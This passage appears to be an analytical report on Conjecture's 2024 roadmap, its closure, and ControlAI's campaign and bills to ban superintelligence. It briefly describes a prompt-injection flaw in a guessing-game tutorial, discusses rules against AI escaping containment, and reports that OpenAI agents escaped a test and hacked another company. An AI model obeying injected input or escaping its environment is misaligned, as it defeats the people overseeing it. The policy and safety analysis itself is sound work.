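The tutorials also show why the missing features would have been useful. In the guessing game, Edwards asked the model whether the player's guess was right and told it to answer only "yes" or "no". The program checks whether the reply is exactly "yes", so if the model writes "Yes.", the player will probably lose a life for a correct answer. Edwards pointed readers to a better method, in which the programmer specifies the form of the reply in advance. The player's guess also goes straight into the question, so instead of naming an animal, someone could type an instruction to answer "yes".

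The code that Alfour printed has a different kind of mistake. After the model combines two words, the program should store the result for the next player, but it stores a variable called `output`, which no earlier line has set. Many languages would report this error before the program ran, which is the benefit of type systems praised in the roadmap. The error may exist only in the printed version, since the finished game worked. The printed code also looks up "fire" and "water" under a different label from "water" and "fire", so players could get different results depending on the order.

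### Phase 3: more tasks, and the trouble with Voyager

The third phase was "horizontal scaling", or making a system do more kinds of task of about the same difficulty. The inspiration was Voyager, a program that plays the building game Minecraft, which Wang, Xie, Jiang and colleagues described in *Voyager* (2023). Voyager prompts GPT-4 to suggest a task and write a short program for it, then runs that program in the game. GPT-4 uses any error messages to try to fix the program. Voyager stores working programs in a library as "skills" that later programs can use. A program for making a chest, for example, can call an existing one for collecting wood.

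Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as the best earlier method in the comparison and reached some stages of the game up to 15.3 times faster. Without the library, it tended to stop making progress. The researchers did not retrain GPT-4, so everything Voyager learned was in programs that a person could read.

Leahy and Alfour saw this as a way to add abilities without making the underlying model more powerful. They admitted that a similar system with control of a computer's keyboard and mouse would be unsafe by default, because nothing would limit what it learned. But people could inspect each skill by reading the code before running it, watching and pausing it while it ran, or studying the record afterwards.

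The approach works only if the library stays well organized, and Voyager's did not. Leahy and Alfour found sensible skills in it, such as one for making a chest and one for mining coal, but also "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would write one mining skill and let the user specify the material, tool and amount. With ten materials, four tools and five amounts, a system that writes a new skill for each case could end up with 200 skills. If the game's rules for mining changed, someone might have to correct all 200.

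Leahy and Alfour called this the key problem of the phase. They proposed better type systems, tools for stepping backwards through a program's history, and eventually automated reviews by AI. They also wanted to revive measures such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a program and usually equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. This measure would miss Voyager's problem, because each of the 200 mining skills could be very simple even though the library as a whole is complex. Leahy and Alfour did say the old measures would need improving.

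Conjecture said it had built several debugging tools, including programs that look inside a neural network to find out why a prompt failed, but that these were "not quite yet ready for wider release".

#### Does AI-written code become unmanageable?

Voyager was an experiment with a 2023 model and no human programmers to clean up its code. Leahy and Alfour made the much broader claim that AI coding assistants were dramatically increasing the complexity of software in general and the number of ways to attack it.

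Conjecture gave no measurements to support its claim that AI-written code makes software unmanageable within months. One way to test the claim would be to compare the share of changes to a program that developers reverse before and after they start using AI. If the claim is correct, that share should rise.

Even if that share stayed the same, slower damage could be building up. Developers reverse a change when they notice that it has broken something, so they have no reason to reverse 200 mining skills that all work. If AI doubled the number of changes, an unchanged share would also mean twice as many reversals, and people would have twice as much new code to understand. In the Oracle story, too, the program worked and customers paid for it. A better test would measure how long developers take to make a typical change to the same program after several years of AI-written additions.

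### Phase 4: teaching a model one fact at a time

Some abilities don't fit into small programs. Leahy and Alfour mentioned tasks that have to be done quickly, matters of style, and facts that a model should always have available. For these, developers have to change the model itself. Leahy and Alfour called this "vertical scaling" because it would allow a system to do harder tasks.

The usual method is to train the model on more data and see whether its scores improve. Leahy and Alfour wanted a procedure they called deliberate teaching, in which a developer would add one piece of knowledge, check that the model had learned it, find out how it affected the rest of the model's knowledge, and undo the change if something had gone wrong. For example, after teaching a shop's model that customers have 30 days to return a purchase, the developer would check that it answers questions about returns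 correctly and hasn't started giving 30 days as the delivery time.

This is hard to do with an existing model because nobody knows everything that is already in it. Leahy and Alfour therefore imagined an "empty language model", which developers would first train only on patterns, without facts, and then give facts one by one. The developers would know what information had gone into the model and what general conclusions the model had drawn from that information. Leahy and Alfour called the record of those conclusions "cognitive provenance". They hoped this would let developers test parts of a model separately and even give formal guarantees, which was impossible for current AI according to the diagnosis.

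The roadmap did not explain how to separate patterns from facts. Some cases are clear, such as grammar, which is a pattern, and the date of a battle, which is a fact. But a model can hardly learn how to use the word "melt" without learning that heat melts ice. Removing facts after training is also difficult. One reader of the roadmap reported almost getting a small Google model to forget who Michael Jordan was.

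Leahy and Alfour wrote that building a true empty language model was too expensive. A reader asked why, saying that the obstacle seemed to be a lack of theory. Leahy answered that he needed experiments before he could make progress on the theory, and that these required a large computing cluster and a new research team. The reader suggested that a PhD student with two graphics processors might make a start, and that a prize might attract one.

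In the meantime, the company was studying fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It wanted to teach a model a set of facts or instructions, predict how the model would generalise from them, and prevent it from learning anything else. Leahy and Alfour gave an example of unwanted learning, in which a model learns about human psychology from programmers' code comments.

They called this research "highly speculative", but also reported significant progress and wrote that they "think we know how to get all the way". They published no results that would help readers judge which description was more accurate. In the comments, Leahy said he was most confident in the first three phases.

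### Phase 5: cognitive emulation moves to the end

CoEm was Conjecture's primary research direction in February 2023, and in July 2023 the company wrote that it was building CoEm "in the near term". In the December 2024 roadmap, CoEm was the last phase, and Leahy and Alfour introduced it as worth "speculating a bit further" about.

Leahy and Alfour gave one example of a milestone, a CoEm project that would systematically collect mathematicians' many techniques for attacking difficult proofs and turn them into reusable parts for cognitive software. Mathematicians mostly pass these techniques on in conversation and seldom write them down. The experts would come to understand their own methods better by explaining them, as teachers do. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had much more to say about human cognition and how to emulate it, but left that for "another day".

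Some of the change is in terminology. In 2023 and early 2024, Conjecture used "CoEm" for the whole method of breaking a task into simple steps and using language models only where necessary. In the roadmap, most of that method falls under the first three phases, and the name is kept for the final goal of emulating human thought. Leahy and Alfour also said that they had already done "a fair amount of work" on phases 4 and 5. Conjecture did not adopt the new meaning in its sales material. Its product page called Tactics "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and offered to automate customers' work "using Cognitive Emulation", as though it already existed.

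Other changes went deeper:

| | February 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CoEm's place in the plan | Primary research direction | Last of five phases |
| Relation to AGI | "A slower path" to it | A way to stay below it, as Leahy told a reader |
| Deadline | Before anyone deploys the first AGI | None |
| What it is for | Speeding up alignment research | Safe and useful software |
| Role of governments | Not mentioned | Necessary, to stop others from building superintelligence |

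The roadmap dropped the deadline because it assumes the world will choose not to go straight to superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan from ControlAI, for how to achieve that. The 2023 proposal had depended on the same condition without saying so, so the roadmap is more explicit about what the plan requires. The assumption also made the plan much harder to fail, because its phases had no deadline to miss and no rival to beat.

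### What readers objected to

Leahy answered several critics at length in the comments on the forum version of the roadmap.

One reader, who had admired Conjecture for concentrating on the danger that AI could kill everyone, wrote that it had "lost the plot" and saw the roadmap as a rant against AI-generated art and useful coding tools. Leahy pointed to a 100-page explanation of extinction risk that he and others had published the month before, and to his many interviews on the subject. He wrote that the roadmap was a technical plan and that he had deliberately avoided the alignment field's usual vocabulary. He thought complexity was the core of the problem, and that the technical danger would be almost solved if people had simple designs for superintelligent systems that they fully understood.

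The complaint is partly fair. Leahy and Alfour said near the beginning that people were unlikely to survive being replaced by AI, but they spent far more space on the quality of internet content than on how extinction might happen.

A more technical reader thought the roadmap was missing a part about alignment. Researchers had long worried, for instance, that almost any goal would give an advanced AI a reason to seek power, and that a system able to modify itself might change its goals. The reader asked what tools Conjecture expected to develop for such problems, and warned against leaving the hardest part until last, because it would be easy to work on simple, readable systems for years without learning anything about powerful ones.

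Leahy answered that CoEm was meant to make these problems irrelevant. A developer who can't be sure how a system will behave can decide not to build it, build a simpler one, and learn from that. He also said that talk of an AI's "goals" might just reflect ignorance of how it works. He compared it to psychology, which may be the best way to predict a person if you know no biology, but which you wouldn't need if you understood cells well enough to build a living being from scratch.

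The first answer works only if developers can recognise when they stop understanding a system. Leahy admitted that developers had no theory for determining in advance which problems ordinary code can solve and which require a neural network, and he considered this a vast unsolved question. Conjecture would have to rely on practical rules, such as using as much code as possible. The reader found the second answer even less persuasive, and thought that describing a system by the outcomes it pursues can be accurate even though it leaves out detail.

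The same reader challenged the roadmap's most optimistic claim, that whatever makes AI more useful will also make it safer. The reader objected that developers often make AI more capable by making it less readable. Leahy replied that this was a political decision, and so a problem for governments. The reader answered that relying on governments was a bad idea here, because the line between readable and unreadable systems is vague and the incentive to cross it is enormous.

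This exchange shows a gap in the plan. It is much harder to write a law against programs that people don't understand well enough than a law against training above a certain amount of computing power, which inspectors can measure. To write the first kind of law, Conjecture would have needed a way to measure understanding, and phases 3 and 4 were supposed to produce the tools to do so.

Another reader worried about time, because Conjecture seemed to be starting over while other companies raced ahead. The reader also worried that Conjecture might draw talented people away from work on the safety of the AI that was actually coming. This reader thought agents built from language models could be made to follow instructions well enough, even if their alignment was far from perfect, and liked the part about Voyager because its readable programs might help with this.

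Leahy agreed that the situation was bad and wrote that he did not think humanity was "going to make it". He described CoEm as the minimum that science requires, and said he would have chosen a much more demanding plan if he had unlimited money and 200 years. In his view, more optimistic plans relied on luck, such as language models turning out to be naturally kind. He also considered government action essential, because no technical research helps if someone else is free to build a dangerous system. The two never settled whether aligning ordinary models well enough was less likely than an international halt to superintelligence.

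### What appeared after December 2024

Conjecture published the two tutorials within two weeks of the roadmap and opened a page of games that people could play or copy. In April 2025, Edwards's tutorial was still the newest item on Conjecture's list of articles. By June 2026, neither tutorial was on the list. The product page still carried a call for partners for Tactics in August 2025, seven months before Leahy announced the end of the company.

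The roadmap therefore had about 15 months in which to produce results. Its phases score as follows on what was public before the closing retrospective:

| Phase | Status claimed in December 2024 | Later public result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tactics platform | Ready to try, in alpha | Two tutorials and hosted games | Delivered as an early version |
| 2. CTAC language | Early proof of concept | The same version, used in the tutorials | First version delivered; full language unreported |
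| 3. More tasks | Some tools working in-house | None | Unreported |
| 4. Harder tasks | "Significant progress" on fine-tuning | None | Unreported |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Some work done, mostly speculative | None | Unreported |

The phase 1 score is for something that already existed when Leahy and Alfour wrote the roadmap, so it is weak evidence of whether Conjecture can carry out a plan. The table omits the empty language model because Leahy and Alfour said from the start that they could not afford it.

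Conjecture's infohazard policy could explain its silence about phase 4, since a new way to teach a model facts might speed up AI development. Leahy and Alfour had also warned that this research was unlikely to reach public products soon. But they had invited outside developers to try CTAC, so the company had good reason to announce improvements to it.

Alfour had made a smaller promise of the same kind, to write a follow-up on connecting a tactic to a website once the documentation was better. The follow-up was not on Conjecture's list four months later, and it would not have required a computing cluster or a new research team.

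## Policy work by Conjecture and ControlAI

Conjecture's December 2024 roadmap could work only if governments stopped everyone from building superintelligence, but the founders had not set up the company to bring that about. The company's November 2022 retrospective says they were "initially dismissive that coordination was tractable". They changed their minds within eight months, partly because other alignment groups were more willing to cooperate than they had expected. They had also found that many machine-learning researchers had never heard a strong technical argument for alignment.

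In its first coordination work, including the research debates, Conjecture tried to persuade other researchers. From 2023 its leaders increasingly tried to persuade governments, but a separate organisation, ControlAI, produced most of the countable results.

### Advice, a summit and MAGIC

Andrea Miotti, who had introduced the debates, also worked on policy at Conjecture. In July 2023 he published advice for the Foundation Models Taskforce, a new UK government body that soon became the AI Safety Institute. The government then invited Conjecture to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. According to ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for lawmakers, 28 governments agreed there to intervene in AI development that poses severe risks, but companies' commitments remained voluntary. The invitation shows that officials were willing to listen to Conjecture,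 but it doesn't show that the company influenced the agreement.

In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Member states would jointly support one highly secure institution, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow systems. The three deliberately left open whether such a ban was politically possible and how to write it into law. ControlAI later worked on both questions.

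### Who was behind ControlAI

ControlAI names Miotti as its founder and chief executive. *The Eight-Year Influence Operation* (Ji, 2026), a blog post hostile to the group, says it became a company in 2023. Metacast's *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti* lists ControlAI's early causes as controlling deepfakes, scaling and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

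Ji wrote that the only publicly named funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, and concluded that Anthropic benefits from ControlAI's work. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's goal of banning superintelligence, because a ban would restrict Anthropic's research as well as its rivals'.

Leahy did not announce his move to ControlAI until March 2026. The two organisations shared people and ideas, but ControlAI's results do not count as results of Conjecture's plans.

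Leahy, Alfour, Scammell, Miotti and Adam Shimi wrote *The Compendium* in 2024 to explain to people outside the field why they expected the race to AGI to end in disaster. It is the 100-page explanation of extinction risk that Leahy recommended to a critic of the roadmap, and it is not on either organisation's list of promises. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, from October 2024, is about what governments should do.

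### How *A Narrow Path* works

*A Narrow Path* has three phases, and its summary gives a duration only for the first:

- Phase 0, Safety. Countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
- Phase 1, Stability. International institutions keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between countries or because somebody breaks the rules.
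- Phase 2, Flourishing. Scientists learn to measure intelligence, and engineers learn to build powerful AI that is safe by design and stays under human control.

In its brief for lawmakers, ControlAI proposed national regulators with the power to enforce four prohibitions. AI systems would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape the environment their developers put them in, or improve other AI systems. Developers would also not be allowed to build "unbounded" systems, meaning those for which nobody can give a robust argument that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities. The last rule would make the aim of Conjecture's CoEm programme a legal requirement.

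The regulator would also issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations computers perform in training. Data centres and cloud providers would need the second if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and would have to check who their customers were. The third would cover applications built on a licensed model, and approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

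The two thresholds fit together. A data centre exactly at the second limit would need this long for a training run exactly at the first:

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁷ FLOP per second = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years

The regulator would therefore know about any single data centre that could train such a model faster than that.

A slow project like CoEm needed a policy of this kind. A 20-year ban starting in 2024 would last until 2044, long enough even for a 15-year project. Phase 2 also describes much the same science Conjecture wanted to do.

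The fit is imperfect, though. A regulator might have classed CoEms that did alignment research as AIs improving other AIs.

### The case against it

#### Where AI research begins

The prohibition on AIs improving AIs drew the most detailed criticism. starship006 (2024) thought at least two of the other three rules were reasonable but this one was extreme. It would apply when an AI has "a major role" in improving another, but not when a coding assistant fixes typos or writes trivial functions. Many programmers have an assistant write a whole function and then edit it, so nobody could say where a major role begins. AI companies would also have enormous incentives to loosen the definition. starship006 expected the rule to be either too strict to introduce or too weak to be useful.

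On the forum version of *A Narrow Path*, a co-author replied to a critic that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning AIs that developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand, so most software would be unaffected. The critic pointed out that this definition seems to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

The bill that ControlAI later drafted for the UK has a clearer test, based on whether a person specified or approved the AI's aims and methods before each important stage of the research. An inspector could check that more easily than whether a contribution was "major". But a company could still have somebody approve every stage without reading anything. The draft discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement elsewhere, but not in this test.

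#### Cheaper training

Another commenter, who had written a rival plan, thought the main weakness was the reliance on large data centres, because monitoring them does little to stop people from finding better algorithms. If, for illustration, the computing needed to train a given model halved every year, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 10¹⁹ after 20 years. A data centre just below the licensing threshold could then train it in about a minute and a half.

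ControlAI's proposals partly address the problem of improving algorithms. A safety board could change the thresholds, the four prohibitions would apply even below them, and a ban on AI-led research should slow the discovery of better algorithms. But in a June 2026 article for Persuasion, Miotti wrote that within a few years the resources for building superintelligence might become too small to monitor. He gave this as a reason to act quickly, but it also raises doubt that any ban based on computing power would last 20 years, since starting early would not stop algorithms from improving.

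#### Enforcement and China

Miotti's case that governments could enforce a ban is fairly good for now. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia designs most of the best chips. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and researchers have used freely available satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

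It is harder to decide what to do about a country that refuses to join. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), Miotti proposed that the United States and its allies begin with bilateral agreements, including with rivals, and back them with deterrence and control over chips. He no longer described a central institution like MAGIC, and wrote that the plan "does not mean a global regulator". Under his plan, a coalition of strong countries would ban superintelligence at home and use measures such as sanctions and export controls against anyone else who tried to build it.

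Miotti argued that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own security forces. This is true if every government believes superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But a government that thinks its own scientists can control superintelligence will see it as a decisive advantage over its rivals, which the ban would increase.

He also compared the problem to nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945, though nine countries now have them. Arms control has slowed their spread and made their use less likely, but ControlAI's plan fails if even one country builds a superintelligence.

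#### Lost benefits

Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026), an attack from the American right, made the economic objection most bluntly. It called the proposed US ban an import of British overregulation and warned that the ban could outlaw familiar technologies that outperform people only at narrow tasks.

Miotti says he wants to ban superintelligence and leave AI for science, defence and business alone. That distinction works for a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, but less well for general-purpose models, which people use for medicine and science and which also keep getting better at hacking. An effective ban would have to stop some of the progress in these models, and under ControlAI's UK draft, intending to produce benefits is no defence.

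The disagreement is mostly about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. Someone who considers this likely gives up almost nothing by forgoing superintelligence, but someone who puts the risk at 1% is being asked to delay possible cures for decades, and may prefer to slow development and spend more on safety. Miotti rejected mere "pacing", which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for, saying it would "do nothing" about the threat. That claim goes too far, since Phase 0 of ControlAI's own plan is largely a way to gain time for research.

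One forum reader checked the sources in the plan's introduction and found them uneven. For example, the plan claimed that people can create AI to rival humanity and cited an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that the article did not support it.

### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI started approaching UK parliamentarians in late 2024. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, contains the most detailed figures. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declared.

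By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, almost equally divided between the two houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three of the 9 to 15 staff did this work. Roughly half of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

The statement is milder than ControlAI's goal. Its signatories agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and ask for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they do not call for a ban.

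lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and placed it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. The result depends on whom one counts. ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months come to about 94 a year, twice the rate of Zero Hour, a climate campaign. But only about 46 of the signatories were MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour won over MPs at the same rate, and the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 in about 12 months. ControlAI did start with no contacts and a subject that few politicians had heard of, while most of the other campaigns had public opinion or an established movement behind them.

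By August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany, as well as the UK prime minister's office. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers supported ControlAI's campaign.

Some supporters raised the matter in Parliament. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government in the House of Lords about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its help, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which ControlAI had helped to draft. The amendment would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

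### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. ControlAI had written it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

A ban on superintelligence has to work before anyone has built one. The definition in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft, depends on what a system could do. A superintelligence is an AI that can seriously damage UK security because it is able to neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

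- Resources, beginning with computing power. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers and report suspicious use.
- Skills, which are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons or other dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models better at these.
- Automated AI research, which would be a crime in itself.

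The maximum penalty for an individual would be life in prison. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed.

The draft would therefore affect AI companies long before they came close to superintelligence. A company that deliberately trained a model to be better at hacking autonomously would be committing an offence. This may be the only way to make the ban work, but it makes the bill broader than its name suggests.

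Three days after the bill's introduction, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

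The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later argued that the UK had effectively banned superintelligence already. According to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), he said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. Neither amounts to a ban, because companies can build data centres and pay for copyrighted text, and copyright law on training would not stop anyone in the UK from running a superintelligence trained abroad.

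The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's general principles, for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq expected this one to go little further. Sobel wanted the bill partly as a means of pressure, and wrote before introducing it that it would force the government to "reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

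### The Sanders and Casar proposal

In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

ControlAI had a smaller part in the U.S. bill than in the British one. Ji first wrote that ControlAI had drafted both, and Townhall spread a similar accusation. On 9 November Ji published a correction quoting September reports from TIME, which said ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one", and Wired, which said ControlAI's American division had "provided input". Ji still objected that neither sponsor's press material had mentioned ControlAI.

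The proposals support the corrected version. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This definition is much broader than the British one, but it doesn't cover the narrow tools that worried Townhall. Sanders and Casar would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Miotti wrote that ControlAI had shown its own draft to congressional offices of both parties, and that the draft would let other AI development continue.

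The American proposal had not yet been introduced when it was announced, though some reports treated it as a bill already before Congress. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office called it "forthcoming legislation" in its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A few days later, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Pinsent Masons still expected the bill to be introduced in the coming weeks and gave it little chance in a Congress with a Republican majority. Any bill that Congress has not passed when it ends in January 2027 will lapse.

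### Measuring policy against research

Anyone can check most of ControlAI's goals without knowing how its staff work:

| Goal | What would show success | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public support from lawmakers | Names on the statement | More than 125 in the UK |
| A ban in the UK | An Act of Parliament | Bill introduced, government opposed |
| A ban in the US | An Act of Congress | Proposal announced |
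| An international ban | A treaty in force | None |
| No superintelligence for 20 years | Nobody builds one | Too early to tell |

Conjecture's research goals were harder to check than those of a lobbying campaign, which has to make its signatures public to put pressure on a government. Conjecture never said how an outsider could tell whether a system was bounded or how much Magic it contained, and it could keep its research results private.

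It is much harder to tell how far ControlAI's work contributed to its numbers than to tell who produced a research result such as the sparse autoencoder report. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked another company. The letter to Burnham appeared three days after an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that his colleagues thought superintelligence could kill everyone by 2030. Some of the 70 signatories had probably heard ControlAI's arguments first, but others may have signed because of the news.

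The last goal in the table has a similar problem. If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2044, a ban may have worked, or superintelligence may have been harder to build than ControlAI expected.

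## The March 2026 closing retrospective

In March 2026, 15 months after the roadmap came out, Leahy published *Conjecture: A Retrospective* in his newsletter. He announced that the Conjecture project was drawing to a close and that he was becoming US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised.

*Lessons from Connor Leahy*, an online list of 72 takeaways from his interviews and writing, attributes eight of them to the retrospective. Each is a paraphrase of a sentence or two. They show some of the subjects Leahy raised, but he may have discussed others.

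According to one entry, Leahy founded Conjecture partly because EleutherAI's reliance on volunteers had limited sustained safety research. This explains why he wanted paid staff but not why he chose a for-profit company, since a charity can pay salaries too. In April 2022 he had preferred investors because they offered more money at once with fewer conditions. None of the eight entries covers whether he would choose a for-profit company again.

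Another entry gives Leahy's view that working in London had kept Conjecture at some distance from San Francisco's accelerationist culture, in which people want AI to advance as fast as possible. This is the only advantage for the company that appears in the eight entries.

### The 2025 pivot

*Lessons from Connor Leahy* reports that Conjecture made a product pivot in 2025 and then ended. The list gives no details of the pivot, but there are two likely candidates.

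The pivot may have been the move to Tactics, in which case the roadmap was part of it. In early 2024 Conjecture was building systems for individual business customers, whereas any developer could try Tactics. Conjecture still advertised the platform on its *Product* page in August 2025, under the slogan "Programming for the AI Era", and promised users they could review every step of a process.

Or Conjecture may have switched to another product during 2025 and left the old page online. The two Tactics tutorials disappeared from the company's list of articles, which fits this version slightly better, though a website redesign could also explain it. If it did switch products, Conjecture dropped its plan for "2025 and beyond" within about a year and told the public only when it closed. The roadmap as a whole would then count as replaced with an explanation, although the explanation came late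 and the last three phases have no reported results.

The list presents the pivot as an example of how "funding constraints and commercial competition" can redirect a safety research agenda. This is an outsider's interpretation, and Leahy may have described the pivot differently.

A rough calculation makes the part about funding plausible. Conjecture had raised about $10 million by June 2023, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, the post by Omega, and it had 20 staff the following February. Suppose each person cost $150,000 a year in pay and office space:

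20 × $150,000 = $3 million a year

At that rate, $10 million would last a little over three years, without any spending on computers. Conjecture lasted four years, but it had only seven people at first, later had some customers, and may have raised more money after 2023. Even so, these figures suggest it had little money for the computing cluster and new research team that Leahy said in December 2024 he could not afford.

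### Did businesses want what Conjecture was selling?

In February 2024 Leahy had expected commercial demand to support Conjecture's safety research. He said the company was "all in on CoEm", "the AI businesses actually want to buy", and had never been so certain of its path. If he was right, Conjecture could fund the research by selling its results, and a shortage of money should not have forced it to change direction.

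The pivot therefore counts against his forecast. It is weaker evidence about demand for reliable AI in general, because Conjecture may have charged too much, sold badly or never made its systems work well enough. The company had also published no measurements of its systems' reliability, so a prospective customer would have had to run its own tests.

Competition could have hurt Conjecture even if its systems worked perfectly. Suppose a firm uses an ordinary language model to read invoices. The model gets 3% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $20 to fix, so corrections cost $600 per 1,000 invoices. An error-free system that cost $60,000 more to set up would pay for itself after 100,000 invoices. If the next ordinary model gets only 1% wrong, the saving falls to $200 per 1,000 invoices, and breaking even would take 300,000.

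These numbers are invented, but whenever a rival's model makes fewer mistakes, perfect reliability becomes worth less to customers who can correct the remaining ones. It is still worth just as much for tasks where one mistake could be catastrophic, which were the tasks Conjecture cared about most. The commercial case for CoEm could therefore weaken while the safety case stayed the same.

On its website, Conjecture compared its strategy to that of the Wright brothers, who had worked out how to control a glider before they worried about its engine, while several of their competitors died testing aircraft they could not control. In this comparison, language models were the engines and CoEm was the aircraft. But nobody could have built a business on aircraft that kept crashing, whereas AI companies sold error-prone language models to hundreds of millions of people, so Conjecture's rivals did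 not have to solve the control problem first. Conjecture also wrote that it made its own "engines", so it was paying for some of the same expensive work as those much richer rivals.

### Leahy's turn to government

Five of the eight entries are about public institutions. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy argued that technology had developed faster than society's ability to manage it, and that better technology would not be enough without trustworthy institutions and competent government. He did not accept that the outcome was inevitable. He still wanted technology to make the world better for people, and chose policy work to pursue that.

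It would be easy to read this as a change of heart after a business failed, but Leahy had been campaigning for three years. In 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In remarks at the House of Lords that year, he proposed three measures:

- Developers as well as users would be liable for damage that an AI system causes, for example when somebody misuses a tool for copying voices.
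- The law would cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a model.
- Governments would have a way to shut down powerful systems, and would test it in advance.

In June 2023, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* linked to about eight podcast episodes with Leahy and about as many press interviews. In the discussion of the December 2024 roadmap, Leahy told a reader that most of the governance work he was involved in went through ControlAI.

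His demands grew over the same period. The 2023 proposals would have limited the largest training runs. In 2025 he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments should prevent superintelligence altogether, at home and internationally, and then regulate related technologies. By 2026 he was calling for an international ban with monitoring.

The emphasis on institutions also follows from CoEm's lack of protection against malicious users. Even if Conjecture had finished its research, someone else would have had to control who used the result and for what.

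Even if Leahy is right that no research programme can succeed without government action, CoEm may still have been a bad one. To judge that, people would need to know how far Conjecture got in building small, reliable parts and joining them together, and where that stopped working.

Nothing in the eight entries suggests that Conjecture stopped because it had run out of time, either. The 2023 proposal had to succeed before anyone deployed the first AGI, and in a 2022 interview Leahy had given a substantial probability to AGI within five years. In 2026 he said that superintelligence did not yet exist. AGI is a lower threshold, and people disagree about whether AI companies have already reached it. Still, the reported product pivot and later closure suggest that the business failed before the deadline arrived.

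### Earlier goals in the closing account

The eight entries cover some of Conjecture's earlier goals much better than others:

| Earlier goal | Treatment in the eight entries |
|---|---|
| Pay for safety research with products | A product pivot, and then the end of the company |
| Pursue several research directions | A period of exploration that led to CoEm |
| Build CoEm | The company's eventual focus, with no result |
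| Get governments to act on AI | The main theme |
| Develop Tactics and its programming language | No mention by name |
| Teach a model one fact at a time | No mention |
| Do research too sensitive to publish | No mention |
| Earn a return for investors | No mention |

Most of the blanks prove little, since eight short paraphrases can't cover four years. The blank for CoEm is more informative. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* has a separate group of nine entries on CoEm and related designs, all from earlier posts and interviews. If Leahy had announced a working CoEm in March 2026, or explained in detail why the idea had failed, that group would probably include an entry on it.

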